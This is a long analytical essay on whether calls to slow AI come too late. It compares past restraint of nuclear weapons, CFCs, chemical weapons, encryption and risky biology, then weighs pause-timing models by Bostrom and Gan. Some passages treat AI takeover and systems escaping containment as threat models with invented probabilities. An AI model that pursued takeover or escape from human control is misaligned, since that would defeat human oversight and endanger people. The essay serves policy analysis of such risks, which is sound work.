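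K3 gave this argument some support. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot was charging far less than the leading American models cost, which raised doubts about how long American labs could keep their prices so high. But the discount was smaller than people expected of an open model. Mowshowitz called K3 only modestly cheaper than its closed rivals and found that it used a lot of computation per task. The investor Tunguz calculated that the typical leading open-weight model cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, though the cheapest cost about 90% less.

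Tunguz thinks competition usually speeds innovation, and points out that OpenAI has halved the cost of running its models. In *Open-source communism*, continuouswritting also doubts that losing some business to open models would reduce research, and compares model weights to source code, which companies have often given away. onusoz (2026) reposted Ball's comments and replied sarcastically that nothing slows progress like the open sharing of science. Investors did not seem discouraged at first, since OpenAI and Anthropic were still planning to raise money at enormous valuations two months after K3 came out.

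Ball was criticising open-weight enthusiasts who also want faster AI progress. The software engineer Jake Gold turned the same idea into a proposal in *An open letter to Dario* (2026). On the day Amodei published his September essay, Gold asked him to call for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold thinks every other way of slowing the leading developers by law would end in regulatory capture. He mostly leaves unstated how the law would slow them, but he presumably shares Ball's reasoning that a company would have less reason to spend billions on its next model if it had to give each one away on release day.

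The law would also remove the time followers now need for copying. In the illustrative example, they would get the capability in month 12 instead of month 18. They would get it later than they do now only if lost profits delayed the leaders by more than six months. Defenders would have no head start, however long the delay. Gold would exempt models that companies keep for internal use, so a company could still use its strongest model to build the next one and publish only the weaker models it sells.

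## What earlier restraints achieved after a technology had spread

Governments and scientists have several times restrained a technology after it had spread, but they rarely took it back from people who already had it. When restraint worked, it mostly prevented further bombs, chemical production or experiments. The record is therefore more encouraging for limits on frontier training than for control of models that people have already downloaded.

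This section compares six cases in which several countries, companies or laboratories had the technology before the restraint began. That criterion excludes some common examples, such as human cloning, which nobody had done when governments began to ban it.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters he feared that ten would have them by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard 2012, *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). China became the fifth in 1964. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let those five keep their weapons while they worked towards disarmament. The other members promised not to build nuclear weapons and to admit international inspectors in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

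Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, with about 12,187 warheads between them, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The four newcomers are Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Israel is weak evidence against the treaty because it assembled its first crude devices during the crisis of May and June 1967, before the treaty opened for signature (Wilson Center, *The 1967 Six-Day War*, 2017). South Africa also built a few bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

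The Washington Free Beacon cites the four newcomers as an argument against a similar treaty for AI. Four is few compared with Kennedy's forecast, but that forecast may be a poor yardstick. Yusuf (2016), in *Nuclear Futures*, reviewed six decades of such predictions and found most of them far too pessimistic, partly because early forecasters looked at which countries could build a bomb and neglected which ones wanted to. In 1957 American intelligence named Canada, France and Sweden as able to produce nuclear weapons within ten years. A 1960 forecast added countries such as Italy, Norway, Switzerland and Australia, though it reported no sign that they were interested. The British politician Denis Healey wrote that year that "no country has resisted the temptation" once it had the ability. Of all these countries, only France built the bomb. If the others never much wanted it, the treaty deserves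 little credit for their not having it.

#### The treaty or American protection

Statistical evidence is mixed on whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Of 13 studies listed in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The effect is hard to isolate because countries choose whether to join, and those with no interest in nuclear weapons sign readily. Members would therefore build fewer bombs even if the treaty did nothing.

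The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by comparing members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14% for a member. If those chances stayed the same for ten years, about half of the non-members would pursue them, but only about 11% of the members. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the two groups cannot be matched perfectly, though CSIS notes that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

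If the treaty worked, inspections are the most plausible reason. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced a nuclear weapon while a member and under inspection. North Korea left three years before its first test. But inspectors missed how close Iraq had come. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators discovered that it had a complete weapon design and may have been less than a year from a test. The inspection agency then began looking for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones, and 133 countries have since accepted a stricter inspection agreement.

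The rival explanation is that American allies didn't need the bomb because the United States had promised to defend them. Bleek and Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) combined statistics with a case study of South Korea and found that such guarantees significantly reduce allies' interest in nuclear weapons. But Sukin calls the evidence for this link tenuous in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*. In her survey experiment with 1,233 people in Britain, a more credible American guarantee increased support for Britain's own nuclear forces, because people feared that the United States would drag them into a war. Britain already had the bomb, so the experiment is weaker evidence about countries deciding whether to build a first one.

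The political scientist Alexander Lanoszka also thinks people overrate alliances. He found that it is easier to keep an ally from starting a nuclear programme than to stop one already under way, according to the University of Waterloo's *Book launch — Atomic Assurance*. That supports the objectors' view that timing matters, although he compared stages within one country's programme, not stages in the bomb's spread around the world.

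Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, credits international institutions, alliances and American law together with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, often with Soviet cooperation. This is the most convincing account, because the measures supported each other. For example, inspections helped assure governments that relied on American protection that their neighbours weren't secretly building a bomb. Together, these policies plausibly kept the number of nuclear states down, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

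Dalton lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as friendly countries where people now debate a nuclear option. The treaty's terms have not changed, but confidence in the United States has fallen, which suggests that the earlier restraint depended in good part on American protection.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

By the mid-1980s companies were producing about a million tonnes a year of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that these gases would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

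Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments later agreed to phase CFCs out entirely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to substitutes, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, and the world has stopped using almost 99% of the chemicals the agreement covers.

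Nobody removed the CFCs already in the air, which last for decades, and old refrigerators went on leaking. A 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. Restricting production late still worked because each tonne that companies did not make reduced the damage.

There is strong evidence that the Montreal Protocol caused the fall in CFC production. Production fell roughly on the agreed schedule in very different economies, and the main CFCs in the atmosphere then began to decline. There was some cheating. Emissions of one CFC rose after 2012, then dropped again after scientists sampled the air and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Complying was also fairly cheap. DuPont, the largest producer, supported limits in 1986, and chemical companies could earn money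 from the replacements.

### Chemical weapons

Both sides used poison gas in the First World War, and several countries held large stocks of chemical weapons during the Cold War. A 1925 agreement banned their use but not their possession. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans both, and 193 countries belong to it. Al Ramiah and colleagues explain that many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses, so members must declare the relevant factories and materials every year and let inspectors check them.

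By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. This is the clearest case of many holders giving up weapons they already had. But the convention did not remove the knowledge of how to make chemical weapons, or restrain everyone. A Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds, and later used chemical weapons again.

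It is uncertain how much the Chemical Weapons Convention changed governments' minds. Gas is of limited use against soldiers with masks and protective suits, so many governments were giving up a weapon they hardly wanted. More certainly, the convention let them disarm without having to trust each other. By contrast, the treaty against developing biological weapons provided for no routine inspections. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that the Soviet Union signed that treaty and then kept developing them.

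### American controls on encryption

The United States long treated strong encryption as a weapon that companies needed a licence to export. By the early 1990s the policy was failing, because researchers had been publishing the main methods since the 1970s. American companies could generally export encryption software only if it used short, 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student broke one of these keys in eight days with borrowed computer time.

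Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program for strong encryption called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. U.S. export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and volunteers abroad scanned it into computers. In January 2000 the government let companies export strong encryption to most customers.

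The controls failed for fairly clear reasons: foreign programmers knew the mathematics, copying was free, and American companies were losing sales. The controls probably did slow the use of strong encryption by ordinary people, who used whatever came with their browser. They also left a lasting security flaw. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use the weak export version, which developers had never removed.

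### Two pauses in biological research

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. Only a few laboratories could do this work, but others were learning quickly. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and ruled out a few experiments altogether.

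The biologists' letter plainly caused this pause. It is doubtful that the pause prevented any harm, because the experiments turned out much safer than people had feared, and officials relaxed the rules within a few years. The pause was also easy to keep because it lasted seven months, most of the researchers depended on public grants, and there was no biotechnology industry yet to object.

The second pause concerned experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. In 2012 two teams published methods for making a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, but officials later allowed 10 of them to resume. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause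 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

Cutting off funding stopped some experiments, but its effect on the danger is unknown. The published methods stayed public, and laboratories with private or foreign funding could continue. Officials and critics have argued for years about whether coronavirus research in Wuhan, partly paid for by an American grant, should have fallen under the pause. Still, both pauses gave people time to write rules that remained after the pauses ended, which is what the signatories of the 2023 AI letter wanted.

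### What separates success from failure

The table compares the six cases, and then AI, on five conditions that make restraint easier. The judgements are rough.

| Case | Scarce physical input | Visible violations | Substitutes | Few producers | Low private gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: mostly contained | Yes, uranium or plutonium fit for a bomb | Often | An ally's protection | Yes | For companies, not for threatened states |
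| CFCs: almost eliminated | No | Yes, in the air | Yes | Yes | Yes, once replacements existed |
| Chemical weapons: declared stocks destroyed | Partly, some ingredients | Partly | Other weapons | No | Yes, for modern armies |
| Encryption: controls failed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Recombinant DNA: pause held | No | Partly, in published papers | Other experiments | Yes | Yes, at the time |
| Virus research: funding stopped | Partly, secure laboratories | Yes, for federal grants | Other experiments | Yes | Yes |
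| Downloaded model weights | No | No | Only for some users | No, once published | No |
| Frontier training | Yes, advanced chips | Partly | Partly, existing models | Yes | No |

Encryption met none of the conditions and was the only outright failure. CFCs met four of them without a scarce input, so no single condition seems to be essential. Six cases are too few to rank the conditions by importance, and the conditions tend to occur together. A scarce input, for example, limits the number of producers and gives inspectors something to count.

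#### Downloaded weights

A downloaded model is much more like the encryption software PGP than a nuclear bomb, since copies cost almost nothing and anyone can rent the chips to run one. Nuclear inspectors can find traces of undeclared material by taking samples around a site, but copying a file to a private computer leaves no such trace.

Substitutes would help only with ordinary users. Refrigerator owners did not care which gas was inside, so replacing CFCs was easy. Most businesses might similarly switch to a safer model if it were cheap and good, but a criminal would not. A rule could also limit the few companies that publish strong open-weight models, but only before release, because afterwards anyone with the file could supply it to others.

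AI models also don't degrade with time as some earlier technologies do. CFCs slowly break down and nuclear warheads need maintenance, but a file containing an AI model can be as good in thirty years as it is today. Chemical weapons controls offer a little more hope, because inspectors monitor ingredients and factories rather than trying to erase knowledge of how to make the weapons. For AI, this would mean controlling the other things an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA.

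#### Frontier training

Training the strongest models looks more like enriching uranium. It needs large numbers of advanced chips, and AI Impacts notes that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain. According to Dalton, a country that wants nuclear weapons needs several years to build them, during which others can try to stop it. With a training run, they have months at most to intervene, and training will gradually become harder to stop as it gets cheaper.

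Violations of limits on AI are harder to see than in the nuclear case. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the example of a data centre training an AI model, which may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine.

For some purposes, there are substitutes for developing more advanced AI. Companies could keep selling current models during a pause, and a country that stopped could ask other countries for access to their AI or protection against it, much as American allies accepted protection instead of building nuclear weapons. Neither substitute would satisfy a government that wanted to lead in AI.

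The comparison with AI is weakest on private gain. AI Impacts studied geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and found that people had held back from technologies worth billions or even trillions of dollars. But much of that value would have gone to the public, not to whoever took the risk, so it isn't clear how tempted anyone was. By contrast, a company with a better AI model can charge for it.

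Nuclear power is the most useful of the three cases here, because many countries already had it when restrictions tightened. According to AI Impacts, American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Because fewer plants were built, engineers learned less about building them cheaply, and countries that still build reactors mostly use designs from before 1970. AI Impacts concludes that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation, since new technology tends to come from a few places that are hard to replicate elsewhere. This is decent evidence that restrictions in a leading country can slow a technology elsewhere. But restraint may have been easier for nuclear power because electricity companies could burn coal or gas instead, and no government feared that a rival with better reactors would dominate it.

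### How far the analogies go

Nuclear restraint is considered a success even though nine states have nuclear weapons. If a single AI system outside human control could cause a global catastrophe, nine builders would be too many, and restraint that left even one might only delay the catastrophe.

A temporary delay could still be worthwhile. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) criticises the habit of treating any pause that cannot last forever as worthless. She lists technologies that people have held back for decades out of caution, including vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Her example shows that restraint can last a long time and can also be a bad idea.

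Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar writing for Verfassungsblog, argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been because weapons that exist are famous and abandoned plans are not. Few people have heard of the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered ended without a bomb. But many of Maas's examples never got past the planning stage, so they are better evidence about AI systems nobody has built than about models already in circulation. Maas also thinks that several conditions that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long wait before any profitable product and control by a single institution, are weaker for AI.

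Other biases can instead make restraint look more successful than it was. People who want to know whether restraint is possible look for successes. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs and nuclear and chemical weapons as plausible cases, but its researchers had not investigated any of them when they last updated the list in 2023. A secret violation also looks like compliance until someone discovers it. Someone counting successful treaties in 1980 might have included the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the Soviet biological weapons programme was still growing.

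In *Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts have used the metaphor of proliferation carelessly since at least the 1960s, and that it makes them overemphasise some parts of nuclear history and overlook others. The word comes from biology, where cells multiply by themselves, but bombs have to be built, and most governments that could have built one decided not to. Model weights fit the metaphor better, because anyone with a copy can make another in minutes, but the next frontier model will exist only if a company decides to train it.

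## How to judge a claim that it is too late

Anyone who claims that it is too late to slow AI, or that there is still time, is comparing two futures: one with a particular policy and one without it. People rarely spell this comparison out. These eight steps do so, and they work on claims from either side:

1. Name the capability. "Hacking" is too broad to check, but "building a working attack on an up-to-date browser" is narrow enough.
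2. Find out who has it now and what else they would need to cause harm, such as skill, materials or chips.
3. Name the proposal. A ban on training stronger models and a ban on publishing weights restrict different people.
4. Work out what would happen without it, including laws that would pass anyway and companies that would slow down for their own reasons.
5. Estimate how long it would delay the capability, both for the developers it covers and for everyone else.
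6. Ask what people would do with the extra time, and who would pay for it.
7. Count the costs, including benefits that arrive later and any advantage that passes to a rival.
8. Estimate how much the call raises the chance that the proposal becomes policy.

The estimates should describe conditions on the day the policy would take effect, which may be long after the call to slow research. The SAFE AI Act, for example, has an 18-month wait.

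### An illustrative calculation

As an invented example, suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, with 3 percentage points coming from capabilities that have already spread and 7 from capabilities still to come. A slowdown would cut the 7 points by a fifth, and a public call for one has a 10% chance of causing it. On average, the call would reduce the risk by 0.1 × 0.2 × 7 = 0.14 percentage points, which is about one chance in 700 of preventing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the call would save 1,400 lives on average.

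If 9 of the 10 points come from capabilities that have already spread, the gain falls to 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02 points. The gain reaches zero only if all 10 points come from such capabilities. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Value in the example | Range | Expected gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 10 points | 5 to 25 points | 0.07 to 0.35 |
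| Share of the risk still to come | 70% | 10% to 90% | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| How much a slowdown cuts that share | 20% | −5% to 50% | −0.035 to 0.35 |
| Chance that the call brings the slowdown about | 10% | 0.1% to 30% | 0.0014 to 0.42 |

The range for total risk is based on figures from other work cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI slowdowns. Surveys of AI researchers gave medians of 5% to 10%, and one forecasting group put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. The other ranges are guesses.

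The formula multiplies its inputs, so halving any of them halves the gain. The most important input is therefore the one people know least about, which is probably the chance that the call succeeds. Varying that chance across its range changes the gain 300-fold. Arguments about lateness concern the share of risk still to come, which changes the gain ninefold across its range. The effect of the slowdown also matters because it is the only input that can make the gain negative.

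Even 10% is a high estimate for a single letter or essay. If a letter raised a bill's chance of passing from 30% to 31%, the right figure for the letter is 1%, and its expected gain is 0.014 points.

### Costs and side effects

A policy's harms and benefits both arise only if it takes effect. The chance of that happening therefore changes how much good or harm to expect, but it cannot turn a harmful policy into a good one.

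Suppose a slowdown removes a fifth of the risk from capabilities that haven't spread, but raises the risk from those that have by a tenth because it deprives defenders of better tools. If 3 of 10 points of risk come from capabilities that have spread, the slowdown removes 1.4 points and adds 0.3, for a net benefit of 1.1. If 9 points do, it removes 0.2 and adds 0.9, so it does harm. On these assumptions, a slowdown does more harm than good once capabilities that have spread account for more than about two-thirds of the risk, so it can come too late well before all dangerous capabilities have spread.

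Someone who can't tell whether the true figure is 3 or 9 can compare the two possible mistakes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, does this for rules that a regulator must choose before knowing how well safety research works. It measures each rule's regret, which is how much more risk the rule leaves than the best choice made with full knowledge. In the example, opposing a good slowdown has a regret of 1.1 points, and supporting a bad one has a regret of 0.7. Supporting the slowdown is therefore the better bet if the chance that the true figure is 3 exceeds about 39%.

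The effect on norms is a separate term because a call can change norms even if nobody slows down. If the call makes mandatory inspections 5 percentage points more likely, and inspections would cut the risk still to come by a tenth, the indirect gain is 0.05 × 0.1 × 7 = 0.035 points. That is a quarter of the direct gain when the call has a 10% chance of bringing about a slowdown, but two and a half times the direct gain when the chance is 1%. For most calls, then, the indirect effects may matter more than the direct gain. But they can also be negative, since people may stop believing those who warned of a catastrophe if the call fails and no catastrophe follows. If this makes a later slowdown 5 percentage points less likely, the loss is 0.05 × 0.2 × 7 = 0.07 points.

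A slowdown could do more harm than good if it loses the lead to a less careful rival. If losing the lead added 2 points to the risk, the slowdown in the first example would go from a net benefit of 1.1 points to a net harm of 0.9. But this harm counts against a slowdown only if the lead would otherwise have lasted, and theft could end it anyway. Harjas (2026) points out in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts.

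### Bostrom on the best time to launch

The calculation so far leaves out people who die while waiting for the benefits of AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on them. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient may die first. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. On those numbers, launching it immediately gives people a longer expected life than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%.

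The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also works out the best delay:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m and n are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives no delay if safety work removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, because progress is too slow to justify waiting. The best delay is about nine years at 10%, four years at 50%, and less than two at 90%, because faster work removes most of the risk sooner.

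A slowdown can reduce risk and still fail this test. Suppose a one-year delay cuts the risk of launching from 10% to 8%. In Bostrom's simplest model, expected remaining life falls from 1,260 years to about 1,257, because the deaths during that year outweigh the safety gained.

However, the result depends on an unrealistic death rate. Bostrom assumes that a constant 2.5% of people die each year, which gives them 40 more years on average. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites are only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. At that rate, the same delay raises life expectancy to about 1,279 years. His simplest model therefore makes short delays look about three times as harmful as they are, though the harm from each further year would rise as people aged.

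Bostrom counts only people alive today, and he has shown in earlier work that someone who also counts future generations could accept far longer delays. Even then, other dangers to humanity add up during the wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder weighed those dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be rational to accept. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusion abhorrent, both for future generations and for people alive today. In *Full speed ahead*, he writes that he is 58 and fears AI will kill him before he is 65.

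Bostrom also doubts that now is the best time for a pause. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he would move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. On this view, a call made today may be too early, and an early pause that seems pointless could make people less willing to accept a later one. But like Alexander's Surgical Pause, the late pause works only for developers with a lead over their competitors that they can use up while paused, and Bostrom notes that the lead is currently only a few months.

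### Gan on when a pause stops helping

Gan's model gives "too late" an exact meaning. It starts from the AI Futures Project's invented example, in which the 18 months that follow fully automated coding carry a 75% risk of takeover. The value of one more month of pause is

v = mA − w

where m is the rate at which a month of safety research reduces all later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger from leaving the current models in use for that month. Danger here is a sum of monthly hazards, and a total of H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to 1.386. At the start, v is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A one-month pause then cuts the chance of takeover from 75% to about 72%.

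As development continues, A shrinks because less danger remains ahead, and w grows because the models already in use become more dangerous. After about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research raises the risk, so it is too late to pause even if nobody outside the company has a copy of anything.

The result also depends on how people use the time. A year's pause at the start, with researchers moved from improving models to safety, cuts the chance of takeover to 15%. If safety research achieves nothing (m is zero), waiting only prolongs the exposure, and a steady slowdown that takes an extra year raises the chance of takeover by 5.4 percentage points. Gan also finds that if safety research is half as productive as the model assumes, no rule can keep each of three companies' risk below about 1.6% a month without causing a delay of more than a year.

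Unlike Bostrom, Gan usually finds that an earlier pause is better. The exception is when stronger AI models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful. In that case, the best pause starts in month 9, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%. No public AI model can yet do all of a software engineer's work, so the first month in Gan's model is still some way off. The results are therefore of little use for judging a pause in 2026.

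At the assumed productivity, the delay means customers lose at least about 4% of the value of AI services over five years under any plan of this kind that keeps both promises. Under a more cautious plan, they lose 13% and have no service for 30 months. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's guesses and Gan's own assumptions, so they show how the inputs interact, not what would happen. Gan also leaves out people who misuse models they have downloaded.

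When nobody knows the inputs, a limit that changes with the evidence is safer than a fixed date. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a company that may ignore some of the harm it causes and may know more than its regulator. If the regulator caps how far the company can scale up in each period, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, society does at least as well as if the regulator had set the pace itself. This holds because scaling up is irreversible in the model, so a company that goes more slowly than the cap keeps the option of stopping. In June 2026, before that summer's incidents, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged the 2023 pause letter premature because people had learned a great deal from stronger models without significant harm.

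### The Washington Free Beacon's claim

The Washington Free Beacon's claim that the "pausers" are too late is about automated hacking with downloadable models. That capability has spread, and the evidence for this is better now than what the article gave in August, though a serious attack still takes some skill.

The article has more trouble with the next step, because it argues against several proposals at once: Mallaby's treaty, Sanders's demand that three companies pause, and the bill against new computing power. Its objection that "no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools" applies much better to the bill than to joint safety principles, which countries could agree on without giving up any tools.

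Without a pause, attackers will probably have downloadable models within four to seven months that hack as well as today's best closed models, if the recent lag between the two holds. A pause would delay the generation after that, and software maintainers could use the time to fix flaws, though with older tools.

Suppose hacking accounts for 2 of the 10 points of risk in the first example, with 1.5 from capabilities that have already spread and 0.5 from capabilities still to come. A pause that cuts the risk still to come by a fifth and raises the risk already spread by a tenth removes 0.1 points and adds 0.15, so for hacking alone it does slightly more harm than good. For the other 8 points, with 1.5 already spread and 6.5 to come, the same pause removes 1.3 points and adds 0.15. The Free Beacon's only evidence that the pause comes too late is about hacking, so it could be right about hacking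 and still be wrong about the pause as a whole.

The three companies were always very unlikely to stop because a senator told them to, and that is a better reason to expect little from the demand than anything attackers have downloaded.

### danielms's claim

danielms argues that there is still time to prevent AI systems from improving their successors until nobody can contain them. The evidence supports this so far, since no public model can replace a research team. danielms adds that the gap between the companies' internal models and open-weight ones is probably widening. If so, a halt at the frontier has more to prevent. But the capability could also appear inside a company before outsiders know about it, and the claim would be out of date without anyone outside noticing.

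The proposal, the Sanders-Casar bill, would make American companies stop for a time, and followers might need about a year to catch up. Without the bill, automated research might arrive within a year or two, or considerably later. The bill's new department would use the time to write safety rules, but writing rules does not make a model safe. Researchers would also need money and access to the strongest existing models. If they lacked either, the delay could resemble Gan's case in which nobody learns anything by waiting.

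The last step is the weakest. Suppose all the calls for the bill together raise its chance of becoming law by 1 percentage point, and the law would cut the remaining risk by 30%. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.3 × 7 = 0.021 points, less than a sixth of the gain in the first example. danielms could be right that there is still time, but be asking for something that probably won't happen before it runs out. In that case, much of the call's value depends on whether it makes a weaker law more likely.

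danielms's employer, which serves open-weight models, could benefit if closed competitors had to stop. That is a good reason to check the argument against independent evidence, but not to reject it.

### Common errors

Dangerous capabilities differ from one another, but people on both sides treat them as one thing. A working attack on Firefox doesn't show that a downloaded model can help a novice make a biological virus, and today's models could be harmful even though nobody has built superintelligence.

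It is also a mistake to dismiss a policy as useless because it is incomplete. Better brakes on new cars are useful even though old cars are still on the road. In the first example, the slowdown removes only 1.4 of the 10 points of risk, before any side effects, but that reduction could still be very valuable.

Supporters of a slowdown often assume that people will use the time it gains. The six months of warning that Astral Codex Ten expects would help only if the leading companies shared what they knew and somebody acted on it. The companies also have other uses for the time. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, grants that their calls for pacing may be sincere but adds that a slowdown would also suit them strategically. A call for a slowdown is therefore more convincing when its supporters name the research, the budget and the people responsible than when they ask only for more time.

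Finally, the lag between models' test scores doesn't show when harm will occur. A downloadable model may match a closed one's scores after four months, but criminals still have to find targets and learn to use it, so the harm may come much later. It may also come earlier, because criminals can sometimes rent the closed model on the day it goes on sale.
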